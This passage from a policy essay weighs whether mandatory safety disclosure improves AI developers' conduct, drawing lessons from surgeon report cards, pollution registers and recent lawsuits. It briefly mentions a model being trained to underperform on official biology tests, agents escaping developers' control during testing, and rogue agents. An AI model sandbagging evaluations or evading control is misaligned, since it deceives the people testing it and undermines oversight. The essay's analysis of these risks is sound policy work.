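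The evidence on surgeons points to harm from disclosure. New York began publishing death rates from heart bypass operations by hospital in December 1990 and by surgeon in 1992, and Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons could see signs of risk that the adjustment missed, so they could improve their published records by turning away the sickest patients.

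*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) looked for this in the records of elderly US patients from 1987 to 1994. It compared bypass patients, whom surgeons can usually choose, with heart attack patients, whom hospitals admit as emergencies. Once the report cards appeared, the patients who had bypasses in the two states were 3.7% to 5.3% less ill than before, relative to the change elsewhere, judging by how much hospital care they had needed in the previous year. Heart attack patients showed no such change. The paper also cites a survey in which 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

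The report cards harmed the sickest patients. Among heart attack patients who had been in hospital the previous year, readmissions for heart failure rose by more than two percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. Healthier patients had more operations and benefited slightly. The report cards also seem to have steered more of the severely ill towards teaching hospitals, which was probably good for them. Dranove and colleagues still concluded that the report cards made patients worse off overall, at least in the short run. Earlier studies that found dramatic improvements had counted only the patients who had surgery.

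Another problem is that companies may improve after disclosure for other reasons, as factories' reports of their toxic emissions show. Under the US Toxics Release Inventory, the public register of chemical releases, reported releases fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994. Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, linked oil refineries' reports to census data on each plant's output and spending on pollution control. The refineries had become cleaner, but strong evidence suggested that this was a by-product of ordinary legal limits on other pollutants. Disclosure may have helped, most probably because state and local governments used the data to write stricter rules.

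Part of the reported fall may also not have been real, because companies supply the figures themselves. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the companies' reports with readings from government air monitors, which didn't always show similar drops. Mistakes can also make a plant look worse than it is. ProPublica sent a reporter to investigate apparently dangerous emissions in Portland, and the data turned out to be false.

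Some companies respond to disclosure rules by shifting harm to places where they don't have to report it. American power plants that emit more than 25,000 tons of greenhouse gases must report their emissions. Niskanen Center's *Public disclosure affects emission rates at fossil fuel fired power plants* found that companies with plants on both sides of the threshold cut emission rates at the plants that had to report and raised them by 25% to 60% at the others.

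### Which conditions hold for AI developers

Disclosure seems most likely to improve a company's conduct when an outsider does the measuring, someone with power over the company reacts to the results, and fixing the problem is easier than avoiding measurement. It also helps if people can compare results and count the harm. AI evaluations meet few of these conditions.

| Condition | In the other industries | In AI evaluations |
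|---|---|---|
| An outsider takes the measurement | County inspectors scored restaurants, but factories reported on themselves | Developers design and run most of the tests |
| Results are comparable | Every restaurant had a grade on one scale | Developers use different tests, or different versions of one test |
| Someone with power reacts | Diners spent less at B-grade restaurants, and states tightened pollution rules | The EU's AI Office can react, but most people at risk can't |
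| Improving is easier than avoiding | A restaurant can clean its kitchen, but a surgeon can refuse a patient more easily than become a better surgeon | A developer can test less, or keep a model for internal use |
| People can count the harm | Hospitals recorded illnesses and deaths | A catastrophe may happen once or never |

Because there are few developers, a regulator can question each of them about every major model, which no county could do with 20,000 restaurants. But customers also have few alternatives, and researchers can't compare hundreds of companies that disclose with hundreds that don't.

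Because the harm is rare, the effect of disclosure is even harder to measure. Suppose a disclosure rule halved the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would rise only from 82% to 90%, so getting through those years safely would be very weak evidence that the rule had worked. For AI, researchers will have to look at earlier signs, such as whether developers add safeguards or delay a release after a bad result.

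When disclosure is voluntary, silence is hard to interpret. Maricopa County in Arizona let restaurants choose whether to have their grades posted online. Bederson, Jin and colleagues, in *Incomplete Disclosure*, found that only 58% of later inspections led to a posted grade. The best A-grade restaurants were less likely to disclose than weaker A-grade ones, perhaps because they felt they had nothing to prove. Similarly, a developer that publishes no system card could have a bad result or could see no need to reassure anybody.

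### How disclosure can backfire

Candid statements end up in lawsuits. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, predicted countless court fights over AI with a "historic paper trail" to draw on. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX to stop what they call unlawful and dangerous development. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' own warnings at length. In one, issued two days before the suit, Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident might do more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover. A company that sells shares must describe its major risks, so Anthropic could hardly have left this one out.

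California sued OpenAI the same month over the Hugging Face breach. In the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state points out that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and argues that the breach was foreseeable. It also cites OpenAI's admission to the Attorney General's office that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

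A company's internal research can become evidence against it. In a case about a user's suicide attempt, Tech Justice Law argues in a press release that OpenAI's own research had shown a risk of loneliness and isolation, and that the company ignored it. The case isn't about dangerous capabilities, but the same reasoning would apply to a worrying evaluation result. A cautious lawyer might therefore conclude that it is safer for a company not to run such studies.

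These cases show that plaintiffs use candid statements, but not that developers have become less candid as a result. The closest evidence is California's allegation that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If that is true, OpenAI was guarded, but companies under investigation usually are, whether or not they have to disclose anything at other times. The legal risk of speaking candidly may also be smaller than it looks. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported that lawyers doubted whether executives' talk of an existential threat would let anyone sue to stop it.

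Reassuring statements carry legal risks too. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe eight suits by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs. Neely (2026), in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*, says the states object to what OpenAI said about ChatGPT's safety, not to the danger of the model itself. California likewise accuses OpenAI of misleading people about its safeguards. A company's lawyers will probably prefer vague statements if a frank warning can be used to prove that the company knew of a danger and a confident reassurance can be used to prove that it misled people.

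A dispute from February 2026 shows why a company might prefer vague commitments. Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking California's law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The group compared OpenAI's safety framework with OpenAI's report on the model. In the report, OpenAI said it needed extra safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed this model lacked. It called the framework's wording ambiguous. Clearer wording would have made the accusation easier to settle, which would have helped the public but possibly hurt OpenAI. Several developers have since weakened their frameworks, though competition could explain this just as well as fear of being held to their commitments.

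Developers also withhold information because rivals might use it, which was Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's assessment. We can only guess whether a rival would have gained much from the hidden material.

A developer can also avoid an alarming result by testing less. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 2% of attempts, a test with ten attempts has an 18% chance of producing at least one success, while a test with 200 has a 98% chance. Google's tests of Gemini 3 Pro used numbers of attempts across this range, so a developer could choose either without departing from normal practice.

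The argument that disclosure leads developers to test less thoroughly rests so far on their incentives. Surgeons responded to a similar incentive, but that doesn't show that AI developers have. OpenAI provided some evidence against the idea when it tested GPT-6 Astra thoroughly enough to put it in the highest risk category and then published the result. Researchers could test the idea by tracking the gap between developers' scores and those that external evaluators get from the same models. If the gap widened after a disclosure law took effect, developers would probably be testing less thoroughly.

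OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason to publish, since an alarming cyber result shows security firms how capable the product is. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview both warned defenders and displayed a model whose successors Anthropic now offers to vetted security teams. These commercial benefits don't establish either company's motive, and Mozilla's repairs to Firefox show that the danger was real. We could learn more about a company's motive by checking whether it gives equal prominence to alarming results about capabilities that no customer would pay for. It might still have an honest reason to publish less about pathogens, though.

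The power companies' behaviour suggests another risk. Under California's law, a developer could keep its most dangerous model for its own staff and tell the public nothing about it. Requiring public reports only at release makes holding a model back more attractive, though an unreleased model isn't evidence of evasion, because companies have many ordinary reasons not to release one.

### Protecting candour and punishing falsehood

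One way to encourage candour is to stop plaintiffs from using a good-faith safety report as evidence against the company that wrote it. The protection would cover only the report, so a victim could still sue over the conduct it describes and prove the same facts with computer logs or witnesses.

Critics of such protection can reply that the fear of being sued makes companies careful. In October 2026, senators from both parties pushed for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, arguing that it would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks by rogue agents (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). Broad immunity would weaken that incentive, and a company might report a danger just to protect itself, then go ahead anyway. The narrow version avoids most of these problems but also achieves less. It would have helped OpenAI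 only a little in California, because the state also relies on an attack that Hugging Face had made public and on OpenAI's own public assurances.

Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report mistakes and near misses confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details before it shares the lessons, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. The scheme excludes accidents and crimes. A similar scheme for AI could collect the near misses that have no reporting deadline under the EU's Code and mostly fall outside California's law.

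Anonymity would be much harder to protect in AI than in aviation. There are thousands of flights a day but only a handful of frontier developers, so a detailed account of an escaped model would often identify the company. Confidentiality also removes public pressure. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012) summarises research suggesting that medical report cards improve care, and lead doctors to avoid sick patients, only when they are public. A confidential scheme might therefore prevent gaming without making anyone safer, unless the recipients could order changes. Confidentiality would work better for near misses than for serious incidents. Aviation authorities publish their investigations of crashes, and AI regulators could do the same for attacks like the one on Hugging Face.

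If governments or independent bodies chose the tests, developers couldn't pick easy ones, and readers could compare the results. But Leslie warned against copying restaurant grades for more complicated services. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) quotes his concern that health plans might change their behaviour to get the best grade, even if the criteria weren't ideal for them. Similarly, an AI developer could train its model to do badly on the official biology questions while leaving related abilities intact.

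The surgeons' report cards show that even a measure chosen by the state can fail if the people it measures control what goes into it. New York and Pennsylvania chose how to calculate the death rates, but surgeons could still affect them by choosing which patients to operate on. AI developers would have similar control if they chose which version of a model to submit, so the outside body would need to select the version as well as the test, and keep some of the tasks secret. Developers would still have to run their own tests, because a fixed set of tests would miss dangers that its designers hadn't thought of.

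Penalties for false statements discourage outright lies, and California's law already includes them, although the fines are small for a large developer. These penalties work only if someone can detect the lie. De Marchi and Hamilton could compare factories' claims with air monitor readings, but most readers of a system card have no independent measurement to check it against. External evaluators with access to the model and the transcripts could provide one.

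These penalties also give companies a reason to say less, since nobody can fine a developer for a claim it never made. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by listing what every report must contain, including the version tested, the number of attempts and any tests the developer started but abandoned. Leaving out an inconvenient test would then break the law as clearly as lying about the score.
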